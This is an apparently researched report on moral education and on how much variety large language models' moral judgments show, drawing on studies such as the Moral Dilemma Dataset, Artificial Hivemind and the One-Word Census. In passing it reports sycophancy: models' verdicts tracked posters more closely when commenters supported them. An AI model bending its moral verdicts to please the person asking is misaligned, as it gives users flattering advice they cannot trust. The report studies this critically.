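Placing someone at a stage takes an interview and a trained scorer, but Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT) uses a questionnaire. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, the second version has five dilemmas. In one, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. In another, a doctor must decide whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. For each dilemma, test-takers say what the character should do, or that they can't decide. Then they rate the importance of each consideration on a list and rank the top four.

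The consideration ranked highest earns four points, and the next three earn three, two and one. The P score is the percentage of points that goes to "postconventional" considerations, which correspond to Stages 5 and 6 and include due process and basic rights. A student who ranks such considerations first and fourth in every dilemma collects five of the ten points each time and scores 50. A newer score, N2, also rises when people rate considerations of personal interest well below postconventional ones. A few items sound impressive but are meaningless, and are included to detect people who choose items for how they sound.

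Neither score depends on the verdicts, but the questionnaire records them. Researchers who kept the raw answers from a trial could calculate the effective number of verdicts before and after the course without testing anyone again.

One of the test's experimental indices, the Humanitarian/Liberalism index, does use the verdicts. Early on, the developers noticed that professionals in political science and philosophy had the highest P scores and tended to choose the same actions. The index counts how often a person's choices match the professionals' choices, from 0 to 5 on the five-dilemma version.

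Unlike an average P score, an average on this index gives some information about spread, because everyone who scores 5 has given the same five verdicts. Suppose a class starts evenly split between acting and not acting on every dilemma. Its average is 2.5, and the effective number of verdicts on each dilemma is 2. If a course raises the average to 4, with four-fifths of the students matching the experts on each dilemma, the effective number falls to about 1.65.

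A rise in P scores could easily come with such a shift. The University of Alabama reports that DIT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, so the two share about a sixth to two-fifths of their variation. The scores still predict other outcomes after researchers control for politics and verbal ability, so the test measures more than liberalism. Still, a trial that reports only the P score can't show whether its students learned to reason better, moved towards one set of verdicts, or both.

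### What the reviews of trials found

*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test (DIT) with groups ranging from junior high school students to adults. Dilemma discussion and psychological development programmes both had modest effects. Courses of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and people aged 24 or over gained more than younger participants.

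The University of Alabama gives figures from a review of more than 50 studies, probably the same one. The effect size was 0.40 for dilemma discussion and 0.09 for comparison groups. An effect size is a difference measured in standard deviations, so if P scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.40 is a gain of 6 points. In a dozen studies of 755 college students, the gain from first year to final year was 0.80. A few weeks of dilemma discussion is thus associated with about half the gain seen over a degree, although students in both settings were also getting older and learning other things.

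Randomised trials offer better evidence, because chance decides who gets the teaching. *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod and Cahill, 2024) pooled 66 of them, with 9,978 students from primary school to university. Across the 45 trials with control groups, ethics teaching improved moral outcomes by 0.54 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the teaching did better than about 70 per cent of those who didn't. Programmes with student discussion improved outcomes more than those in which students only listened or read, and trials that compared two kinds of ethics teaching also tended to favour discussion.

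Noetel and Basarkod (2026), in *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong*, describe a later, larger version of the review, covering 92 randomised trials with 12,693 students in 20 countries over nearly five decades. In 54 of the trials, the control group had no ethics lessons. Students who had ethics lessons were better at recognising ethical issues and reasoning about them, and more inclined to prioritise doing the right thing. Four in five trials found meaningful benefits. The review did not measure students' long-run behaviour.

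Noetel and Basarkod write that programmes that used only lectures and readings did not work well. CathNews, an Australian Catholic news service, reported the finding more cautiously, saying there was no clear evidence that such programmes work. The cautious version is safer because a few small trials can easily miss a real benefit. But direct comparisons in the earlier version of the review also favoured discussion, so its advantage over passive teaching looks solid.

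Other evidence is less favourable to discussion. Among 330 ethics training programmes that researchers sorted statistically into eight types, general discussion had an effect size of only 0.31, compared with 0.50 for training in professional decision-making and 0.46 for training in the rules of a particular field. Data on courses in responsible research, covering 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, show a similar pattern. These courses worked best when learners were emotionally involved in thinking about how to deal with a problem, and significantly less well when learners mainly deliberated about it intellectually.

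Part of the gap may come from what the trials measured. In an earlier synthesis of science-ethics courses, the average effect was 0.78 on tests of knowledge and 0.25 on tests of moral judgement. Learning who counts as an author on a scientific paper is easier than learning to judge hard cases well, so courses that researchers usually assess with knowledge tests will look more effective. Courses in a field's rules are also meant to produce uniform answers. A laboratory director, for example, wants every researcher to give the same answer about whether to delete inconvenient data. A teacher has much less reason to want a single answer in Mara's case, because no rulebook settles what a good friend should do.

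The weaker results don't overturn the case for discussion, but they show that "students talked about ethics" is too vague a description of a treatment. Asking students what they would do in Mara's position, with the friend's scholarship at stake, may teach them more than asking whether loyalty outranks honesty.

### Why a higher average doesn't reveal the spread

These reviews report how much teaching raised average scores. They measure the gain in standard deviations, so they can't show whether teaching changed how spread out the scores were.

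A course can have a larger effect size because it made its students' scores more alike, even if it raised the average no more than other courses did. Researchers commonly calculate effect size by dividing the difference between the taught and untaught groups' averages by the groups' pooled standard deviation. Suppose an untaught group averages 35 on the P score, with a standard deviation of 15, and three courses each bring their students to an average of 43. In course A everyone gains equally, so the standard deviation stays at 15. In course B the lower-scoring students gain more, and it falls to 10. In course C the higher-scoring students gain more, and it rises to 20. The effect sizes are 0.53 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.45 for C.

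Comparing the standard deviations of taught and untaught students would remove the ambiguity, but a single trial is seldom big enough. With 50 students in each group and no true difference in spread, one standard deviation could easily be a quarter smaller than the other by chance, or nearly a third larger. With 3,500 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 3 per cent, though the true margin for pooled trials would be wider because trials differ and students in the same class influence one another. Pooling the trials that have untaught controls could therefore reveal a narrowing too small for any single classroom study to detect, and it needs only figures that trials often report.

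Even so, it would show the spread of reasoning scores, not of moral views. If weaker reasoners catch up with stronger ones, which most teachers would welcome, the students may disagree about Mara more than before because more of them can defend a position.

Arguing for a verdict usually widens the range of verdicts in a class when few students hold it at the start, and narrows the range when most do. Suppose 20 of 100 students think Mara should report her friend and 80 think she shouldn't. If a teacher who favours reporting wins over 20 more, the split becomes 40 to 60 and the effective number of verdicts rises from 1.65 to 1.96. If 60 students favour reporting at the start and the teacher again wins over 20, the split becomes 80 to 20 and the effective number falls from 1.96 to 1.65.

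### Whether people converge when they deliberate

The best direct evidence on convergence comes from adults discussing public policy. In a Deliberative Poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, organisers recruit a random sample of the public and assign people at random to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in their groups with a moderator who intervenes little, and question panels of experts. They complete the same anonymous questionnaire before and after.

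Researchers have data from 21 such polls, 16 face to face and 5 online, on subjects from health care to foreign policy. Most took place in the United States and Britain. They involved 5,736 people in 372 groups, and because each group discussed several issues, the data allow 2,601 comparisons of a group's opinions on an issue before and after. Opinions are on a scale from 0 to 1, so the standard deviation within a group can't exceed 0.5.

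The standard deviation within groups fell in 59.5 per cent of cases, but the average fall was only 0.013. In a group that started at 0.245, a middling value, that would cut the standard deviation by about 5 per cent and the variance by about a tenth. Two people in a group of twenty could cause slightly more narrowing than this if each moved a tenth of the scale towards the average.

On average, participants' opinions moved by 0.203, or about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but they didn't move much towards one another. The groups' average opinions moved slightly towards the midpoint instead of becoming more extreme. In a separate set of town-hall meetings, where organisers seated people at random tables and surveyed them before and after, the pattern of persuasion also didn't match the usual finding that small groups polarise.

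One explanation is that discussion changes minds in two ways. People seek approval and avoid disagreement, which makes a group's views more alike. They also weigh arguments, which can make their views either more or less alike. Students who have never thought about Mara's case may all choose 4 on the seven-point scale because it is the middle. Once a good argument has started them thinking, some will settle on 2 and others on 6, leaving the class more divided. If students arrive with strong opinions from one-sided sources, the same argument may bring their views closer together.

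The spread can also stay the same while opinions change. *Beyond Polarization* links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss the complex patterns that result. If ten students who would report Mara's friend swap sides with ten who wouldn't, the spread of verdicts stays the same even though twenty students have changed their minds. To find out how discussion affected a class, researchers need to track individual students as well as the class total.

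The design of these polls probably contributes a lot to the result. Organisers don't ask participants to reach a decision together, and they firmly discourage votes and shows of hands along the way. Random sampling brings in people who would seldom meet. A university seminar has few of these protections, and the Konstanz Method has students vote openly and divide into camps. Open votes may push people towards the majority, although systematic evidence on individual design features is scarce. But the method also asks each camp to credit the other's best argument and doesn't ask for consensus, which should help dissenters keep their views.

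In ordinary conversation, people mostly talk to others like themselves, avoid disagreements and have little information to share, so the desire for approval can influence their views more than it does in a carefully run discussion. A chatbot should therefore be compared with the kind of conversation it replaces. A carefully run discussion among strangers reduces the variety of views very little, while a chat with flatmates who already agree may reduce it considerably more.

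### What college does to moral attitudes

*College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used a survey that followed young Americans for about ten years, far longer than the few days of a Deliberative Poll. The survey began in 2002–03 with a nationally representative sample of 3,370 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each was also interviewed. Further waves followed in 2005, 2007–08 and 2012–13, by which time the participants were 23 to 29.

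Higher education increased most students' concern for other people and reduced their concern for social order. It also made them more inclined to believe in definite rights and wrongs, which contradicts the old complaint that universities teach that morality is relative. The effects were strongest among students of the humanities, arts and social sciences, and among those who went on to graduate study.

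Students choose whether to go to college and what to study partly based on values they already hold. Broćić and Miles could adjust for this using detailed information on family background, but students weren't randomly assigned to college, so some of the apparent effect could still come from differences in who enrols.

The larger effects in the humanities and social sciences fit better with the idea that students absorb the norms of their field. If college changed moral views only by improving students' abstract thought and their ability to see other perspectives, physics and business students should change about as much as sociology students. If students do absorb their field's norms, a discipline works somewhat like a shared adviser, except that students in different fields have different advisers.

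A shift in graduates' average views doesn't establish that they became more alike, and it can make their whole generation more varied. Suppose school-leavers average 4 on a seven-point scale of concern for social order, with a variance of 2. Half of them go to college, where their average falls to 3, and nothing else changes. The variance across the generation rises to 2.25, because graduates and non-graduates now differ. If the graduates also grow more alike, and the variance among them falls from 2 to 1.4, the variance across the generation is 1.95, almost where it began. A survey of the whole generation would then show almost none of the large loss of variety among graduates. If both groups used a chatbot, it would not create this gap between them, so the gap could not offset the narrowing among graduates.

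## The range of moral values in model answers

A student who discusses Mara's case with twenty classmates hears the range of views those classmates hold. If everyone in the class asks the same chatbot instead, the range they hear depends on how much its answers differ between conversations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas from everyday life to compare the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's.

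### How the Moral Dilemma Dataset works

The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, asks about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate degree. Strangers reply with a verdict and a reason. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies.

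Language models train on large amounts of Reddit text, so a model might recognise a post and repeat what the forum's users usually say. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post as a plain story without the forum's jargon. They asked it three times whether each retelling looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2 per cent of retellings that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

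Retelling also reduced sycophancy. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than 90 per cent supported the poster, but much less well when more than 90 per cent condemned the poster. On the retold versions, the models matched them about equally well in both cases.

The researchers put each dilemma to ten models, running each model as many times as there were human judgments. Each run produced a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a short rationale. The gap in verdicts is the difference between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of runs that did. If 60 per cent of people and 90 per cent of runs accept it, the gap is 0.30.

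### Verdicts when people disagree

OpenAI's models had the smallest average gap of any company's, about 0.25, followed by Anthropic's Claude models at about 0.28. The gap was small where nearly all the commenters agreed, but for OpenAI's models it rose to about 0.34 where commenters were almost evenly split.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95 per cent of people agree and 0.45 where 55 per cent do. The growing gap therefore shows that models' verdicts fail to split where people's do, not that models reason worse about hard cases. If people divide exactly in half, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives the same verdict 84 times in 100, and the effective number of verdicts is about 1.55, compared with 2 for people.

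In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) also report that the most common verdict in contested cases was usually "acceptable". A class evenly divided over whether Mara may stay silent could therefore hear mostly that she may.

### Values in the rationales

To compare reasons, the researchers ran every rationale through Value Kaleidoscope, a model that identifies the values a text appeals to. It produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them near-duplicates, such as Michael's emotional well-being and the emotional well-being of somebody's brother. Software grouped these by meaning, GPT-4o-mini labelled the groups, and five people reviewed and corrected them to produce a list of 60 values.

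Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models relied on those values far more heavily.

| Value | Share of model mentions | Share of human mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten commonest on each list | 81.6% | 35.2% |

These shares limit how evenly the other 50 values can be spread, so the effective number of values must lie between about 12 and 18 for the models and between about 39 and 53 for the people.

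The difference is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean entropy was 0.46 for the models and 0.57 for people, with the largest difference in contested cases. If 1 means that all 60 values are equally common, the effective numbers of values are about 6.6 and 10.3. People thus used roughly 1.5 times as many values as the models on one dilemma, but at least twice as many across all the dilemmas. This is probably because models apply much the same values to every case, while the values people use depend more on the case. A student might therefore find a chatbot's appeal to autonomy new in the first week of an ethics course and very familiar by the tenth.

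### Is the comparison fair?

The study compares 32 answers from one model with answers from 32 different people. One person answering the same question 32 times would probably show a narrower range of opinion than 32 people, so the comparison is an unfair test of a model's moral knowledge. It is better suited to the question of narrowing, because students who share a chatbot get answers from the same model instead of from the many people they might otherwise have asked.

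But the result depends on how much randomness the developer or researcher allows. With randomness set to zero, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a fairly low setting in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* and found that GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on all three repeats for 96 per cent of dilemmas. Students also describe a case in their own words, whereas every run in Russo and colleagues' study used identical text.

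The human data has problems too. Reddit commenters are mostly English speakers comfortable judging strangers in public, and they choose which posts to answer. They also read the original posts, whereas the models read the retellings. The models' instructions to act as impartial evaluators and be concise may have discouraged unusual reasons. A class of students might hold a narrower or wider range of views than the forum.

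The size of the difference between people and models could change with a different list of values. The final list counts care, compassion, nurturing, welfare and well-being as separate values, and the software's original groups were poorly separated, scoring 0.09 on a measure whose maximum is 1. Value Kaleidoscope might also detect more varied values in people's writing simply because people write less uniformly.

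Some of the paper's figures suggest a different reading of the result. Of the values that models underused, inclusivity had the largest shortfall, with people mentioning it 41 per cent more often. Yet the values outside the models' top ten make up only 18 per cent of model mentions and about 65 per cent of human ones, so at least one of them must have a share of mentions more than three times as large among people. Both findings can be true if the researchers compared raw counts and the models mentioned at least two and a half times as many values in total. In that case, the rarer values made up a small share of model mentions mainly because the models appealed to autonomy and care so often. One model reply could then give a student more considerations than one human comment, even though the replies together were less varied.

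### Newer models

The ten models included GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced all four. No study found so far repeats the comparison on the leading models of late 2026, but three related studies from 2026 cover models released between these and those of late 2026.

The closest study is *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 500 short moral questions. Three people from a pool of five also answered each question. In one part of the test, respondents who judged an action wrong picked the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as harm, promise-keeping and gratitude. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents' choices by dividing the number of principles both picked by the number at least one of them picked.

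Two people overlapped by 0.42 on average, and two models by 0.69. Average agreement on verdicts across the whole test was much closer, at 0.88 between people and 0.91 between models. Each model counts as one respondent here, like each person, so the objection about sampling one model repeatedly doesn't apply. The pattern was weaker for questions about what people deserve, where two models agreed on the reason 76 per cent of the time and two people 73 per cent. Five annotators are also a very small sample of people.

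*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), by contrast, offers evidence against narrowing. It compares the alternatives that people and models proposed to two-option dilemmas, sorting the values behind them into 16 kinds. For dilemmas in which someone seeks advice, the four most common values made up 61 per cent of the human total, 63 per cent for GPT-5, 57 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 per cent for Claude 4.5. By that measure, two of the three models were slightly more varied than people. Some values were still missing, such as adaptability, which accounted for 6 per cent of the human total and none of GPT-5's. The broad categories may hide finer differences. The task also matters, because asking for a new option invites more variety than asking for a verdict.

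Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, make a stronger case for the models. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should include. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed 100 of these dilemmas, their answers earned only 68 to 72 per cent of the available marks. When the same models wrote their own lists, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

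The models also listed points that the philosophers did not. In 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' lists seemed most distinctive, 11 models produced 5,748 points found only on a model's list, compared with 2,542 found only on a philosopher's. About four-fifths of the models' lead came from advice on how to reason, such as presenting the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits. The capture rates may also be too high. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 86 per cent, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the marking model counted quite general statements as matches.

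Even allowing for lenient marking, models can evidently list many more considerations than they use in an ordinary answer. A student who asks what matters in Mara's case will probably see more considerations than one who asks whether Mara should report her friend. But if a whole class asks what matters, the students may all get nearly the same list.

### Panels of models and Dynamic Moral Profiling

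Russo and colleagues tried two ways of making the answers more varied. The simpler one, a panel, sent each run of a dilemma to one of the ten models at random. Its average gap in verdicts was 0.22, compared with about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.23 for the best single model, o1. In evenly split cases, the gap was still about 0.30. Because combining ten models from six companies helped so little, the models probably tend to favour the same side, just as models can give similar answers to prompts unrelated to morals.

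Dynamic Moral Profiling changes the prompt instead. The researchers count how often each of the 60 values appears in human rationales. For each topic, they draw a set of value frequencies close to the overall ones. They then sample a profile for each run, typically a few values with weights, and tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone. In Mara's case, the profile might be integrity, justice and responsibility in one run, and loyalty, friendship and compassion in another.

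With the panel, the average gap in verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, which the researchers report as a 64.3 per cent improvement. In the most contested cases, it fell from 31 points to 5. The models' ten most common values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent of mentions, and mean entropy rose 13.1 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.52.

Part of the gain in entropy arises because the prompt told the model which values to use. The better match in verdicts is more impressive, since the profiles contained no verdicts and a model could have kept its usual answer and given new reasons for it. Profiles brought no improvement when they were built from moral foundations, a scheme that sorts moral concerns into a few kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty, so the detail in the 60-value list seems to matter.

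The researchers also tried five settings for how far topics could depart from the overall counts, and kept the one that worked best on these dilemmas. The results on 300 new dilemmas from the same forum are therefore a fairer test. On those, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, and entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people.

### What one student would see

These figures all describe many answers, but a student usually reads only one. Suppose a university's chatbot used Dynamic Moral Profiling. One student would get an answer about Mara based on loyalty, and another would get one based on justice. Each student might see only three of the wide range of reasons given to the class, with no sign that a classmate had received different ones. The students would have to compare answers in a seminar to benefit from the variety.

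It is also odd that two students in the same trouble could get opposite advice because the software randomly drew different profiles. Chance also decides which friend a student asks, but a friend who defends loyalty usually believes in it, so the student can argue with them on that basis. The chatbot would generate a defense of justice just as readily if the software had drawn a different profile.

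A model could instead put several profiles into a single answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this Overton pluralism and stresses that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. Every student would then read a broad answer, but they might all read the same one. Under the product rule from ecology, merging the profiles raises the variety within each student, while sampling one profile per student raises the variety between students.

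Russo and colleagues tested a merged version on 100 people, who each compared it with an ordinary answer for five dilemmas. On a seven-point scale for reflecting several reasonable perspectives, the merged answers scored 4.46 and the ordinary ones 4.11. Ratings of clarity and usefulness hardly differed. People preferred the merged answer 51.6 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as statistically significant. But that is 258 of 500 comparisons, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result doesn't show a clear preference. The test didn't measure whether participants could state more considerations afterwards.

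### Differences between countries

A chatbot might answer differently in different languages and so preserve some of the differences between societies. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with 13 questions from two large international surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Respondents rate how justifiable certain acts are on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in each survey language and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by how many people had taken the survey in each language.

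The model's answers varied by language, but the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world was smaller in them than in the surveys. Differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

Most of the narrowing came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered near Western averages in every language. The paper is inconsistent about how these answers compare with local opinion outside the West. According to one passage, the model answers more restrictively than local people. Elsewhere, the paper explains that Western publics are more accepting and that the model's answers cluster near theirs, which implies that the model is less restrictive than local people. The second account fits the reported narrowing better.

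The model rated bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims as wrong almost everywhere, and more harshly than most publics do. Survey respondents also reject political violence nearly everywhere, but the model's answers on it varied, reaching the middle of the scale in many countries. The researchers suggest that these answers depend on how severe an act the phrase "political violence" implies in each language. If so, the extra variety comes from an ambiguous question and doesn't reflect any society's views.

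The method also produces some of the narrowing. The researchers asked the questions once in Spanish and used the same model answers for both Argentina and Mexico. This is partly realistic, since students in the two countries may well type the same question in Spanish, but a student who mentions Mexico might get a different answer. The comparison uses national averages, so it covers differences between countries but not disagreement within them.

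That study tested only GPT-4o-mini, which was already old by 2026. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested several models in nine languages. It used some cases whose moral assessment should depend on local institutions, such as how corrupt officials are, and others where institutions should make no difference. Ratings varied between languages about equally for both kinds. The models' answers therefore differ by language, but the differences don't appear to reflect what people learn from living under particular institutions.

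### Models in a teacher's role

Schools may give students a chatbot that plays the part of a teacher. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to act as teachers and gave them 88 dilemmas from school life, such as conflicts between confidentiality and school rules or between loyalty to a colleague and the school's norms. Nine experts sorted each answer into one of three levels based on Kohlberg's theory. Level 1 answers appeal to obedience and self-interest, level 2 to social rules and expectations, and level 3 to general principles.

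In English, the models' averages ran from 1.97 to 2.81. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, averaged exactly 2.00 on all five types of conflict, so it probably answered almost everything by appealing to rules and expectations. In Chinese, its average was 2.93. The averages of several other Chinese models rose by a similar amount, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 2.75 to 2.64. Two pupils who used the same model in different languages could therefore see different kinds of moral reasoning, though each might see mostly one kind.

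The researchers also gave the models personality questionnaires and compared the results with those of 100 working teachers. The models had more idealised profiles, scoring higher on honesty and humility and lower on emotionality. Their profiles were also more extreme, but this finding is weaker than it looks because the teachers' scores were averaged, which hides the extremes of individual teachers. A single teacher with strong traits might look just as "polarised" beside that average.

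Nobody gave the 88 dilemmas to the human teachers, so the study can't show whether the models' moral reasoning was narrower than that of a school's staff. Teachers may well feel obliged to defend the rules too. But a school has many teachers with different temperaments, and a pupil who finds one too strict can go to another.

### When verdicts change with the wording

Model verdicts can also change for reasons that have little to do with morals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, changed how each was told but not the conflict itself, and compared the verdicts of four models. Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was asked twice. Shifting the point of view, for example by replacing the narrator's "I" with "the main person", changed 24.3 per cent. Verdicts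 were least stable when a model had originally blamed nobody.

The format of the question mattered even more. The researchers asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or put the instructions in a separate message. Any two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the model only the story, with no instructions, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38 to 9 per cent, and 21 per cent gave no verdict. This last format is closest to how a student would use a chatbot, so the forced choices in most tests may exaggerate how often students hear that they are at fault.

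More recent models have similar problems with forced choices. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1.35 million trials. A coherent respondent who says "yes" to "do you approve?" should say "no" to "do you oppose?". With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both almost every time.

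Much of this instability disappeared when Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had another model record it. Those decisions closely matched the models' ratings on graded scales, with a median correlation of 0.87, so the models had fairly stable leanings even though their yes-or-no answers varied. Students mostly write to chatbots in ordinary sentences, so the yes-or-no problem should seldom affect them. Point of view could still affect the answers they get, because one student will write "my friend copied an essay" and another "Mara's friend copied an essay".

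Suppose half the class tells the story one way and half the other, and the chatbot advises the first group to talk to the friend and the second to report him. If every student follows the advice, the class splits evenly and the effective number of verdicts is 2. If the chatbot had given everyone the same advice, the number would be 1. But both groups may have read about the same six considerations, with honesty first for one group and loyalty first for the other. In that case, the class would still disagree, though no student would have gained a reason that the others lack.

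A case from van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows how this can happen. A man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him. They called him paternalistic or judgmental, and one faulted him for not respecting her autonomy, the value that dominates the models' rationales in the Moral Dilemma Dataset.

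Variety that comes from accidents of wording may not last either. These accidents tend to average out over many conversations, as the advice does for students who switch between chatbots at random, so the students' views would still drift together. Disagreements between classmates tend to last longer, because a student who values loyalty will usually bring it up again the next week.

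## Whether different models give the same answers

Different chatbots can keep students' views from converging if each student sticks to one and the chatbots disagree. Sending dilemmas to a panel of ten models instead of one added little variety, which suggests that the models often agree. However, most research on agreement between models has used creative or trivial prompts, and far less has used moral ones.

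### Artificial Hivemind and the metaphors about time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot logs. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. Software then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers get a similarity score of 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

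When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A revised version of the paper more cautiously calls these clusters two visible regions of the plot.

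### What similarity remains after the re-examination

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. The team therefore measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

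Some similarity remains after this correction. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, about 61 per cent of the original study's same-request pairs scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

This kind of measure would probably work even worse for moral answers. One answer might argue that Mara should report her friend and another that she shouldn't, but both would discuss the friend, the copied essay and the scholarship, so their embeddings could be very similar despite their opposite verdicts.

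The original study also had no human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that models had written most of the answers people submitted, and didn't use it as a baseline. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinct answers and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 people writing independently.

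The re-examination also rejected the description of two clusters, though the correction makes the answers about time look more uniform. A model labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90 per cent compared time to a river and 3 per cent to weaving. Of 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, about 80 per cent compared it to a river. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the team tried.

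### The one-word census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for a single word and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. It began in July 2026 with 44 models and by October covered 105, which answered up to 96 questions eight times each. The models said "oak" 95 per cent of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time when asked to pick any word. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses.

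Naming a virtue, the category closest to moral education, produced some of the most varied answers. The most common was honesty, at just 23 per cent. Models may therefore agree less on moral vocabulary than on trees, although naming a virtue is very different from deciding what Mara should do.

The census also includes an imperfect human comparison. In older surveys, US undergraduates listed as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh used the first one each student gave. Across 20 shared categories, the top answer made up 69 per cent of model answers and 36 per cent of human ones. With one vote per model and one per person, the effective number of answers in the 14 categories with full data was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

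Countries were an exception. Two-thirds of the American students named the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France and Canada. Students in Kenya or Brazil would presumably name their own countries, but a chatbot that doesn't know where its user lives would give them the same mix of answers it gives Americans. The models' answers would then add variety within each class but remove differences between classes in different countries.

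A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. When models didn't give the most common answer, they tended to give the same alternative. Of the answers to the condiment question that weren't ketchup, 91 per cent were mustard. In an earlier version of the census, models asked for an unusual fruit answered "durian" 44 per cent of the time. If a teacher tells students to ask for a less obvious view of Mara's case, they might likewise all get the same one.

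Still, some models differed from the rest. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight attempts, while most models usually named another cheese. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual model, and almost a third of its answers were unique to it. But the 87 models from major companies, which students are more likely to use, agreed with one another at least as much as the full set did.

### Whether later training causes the convergence

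Models may become alike because companies train them to be similar assistants, in which case a company could try training its model differently. The similarity may instead come from the text that models first learn to predict, which would be harder to change because companies draw on much of the same text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, August 2026) investigated where the similarity comes from, using open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training.

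The answers were already very similar after the first stage of assistant training, in which a model imitates example answers. Most of the 100 requests had an average similarity above 0.7 at that point, and later training on ranked answers and on rewards for correct ones increased the similarity only modestly. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found a similarity of roughly 0.7 for answers with different ideas. The experiments with metaphors are more informative, because the team counted what each metaphor compared its topic to.

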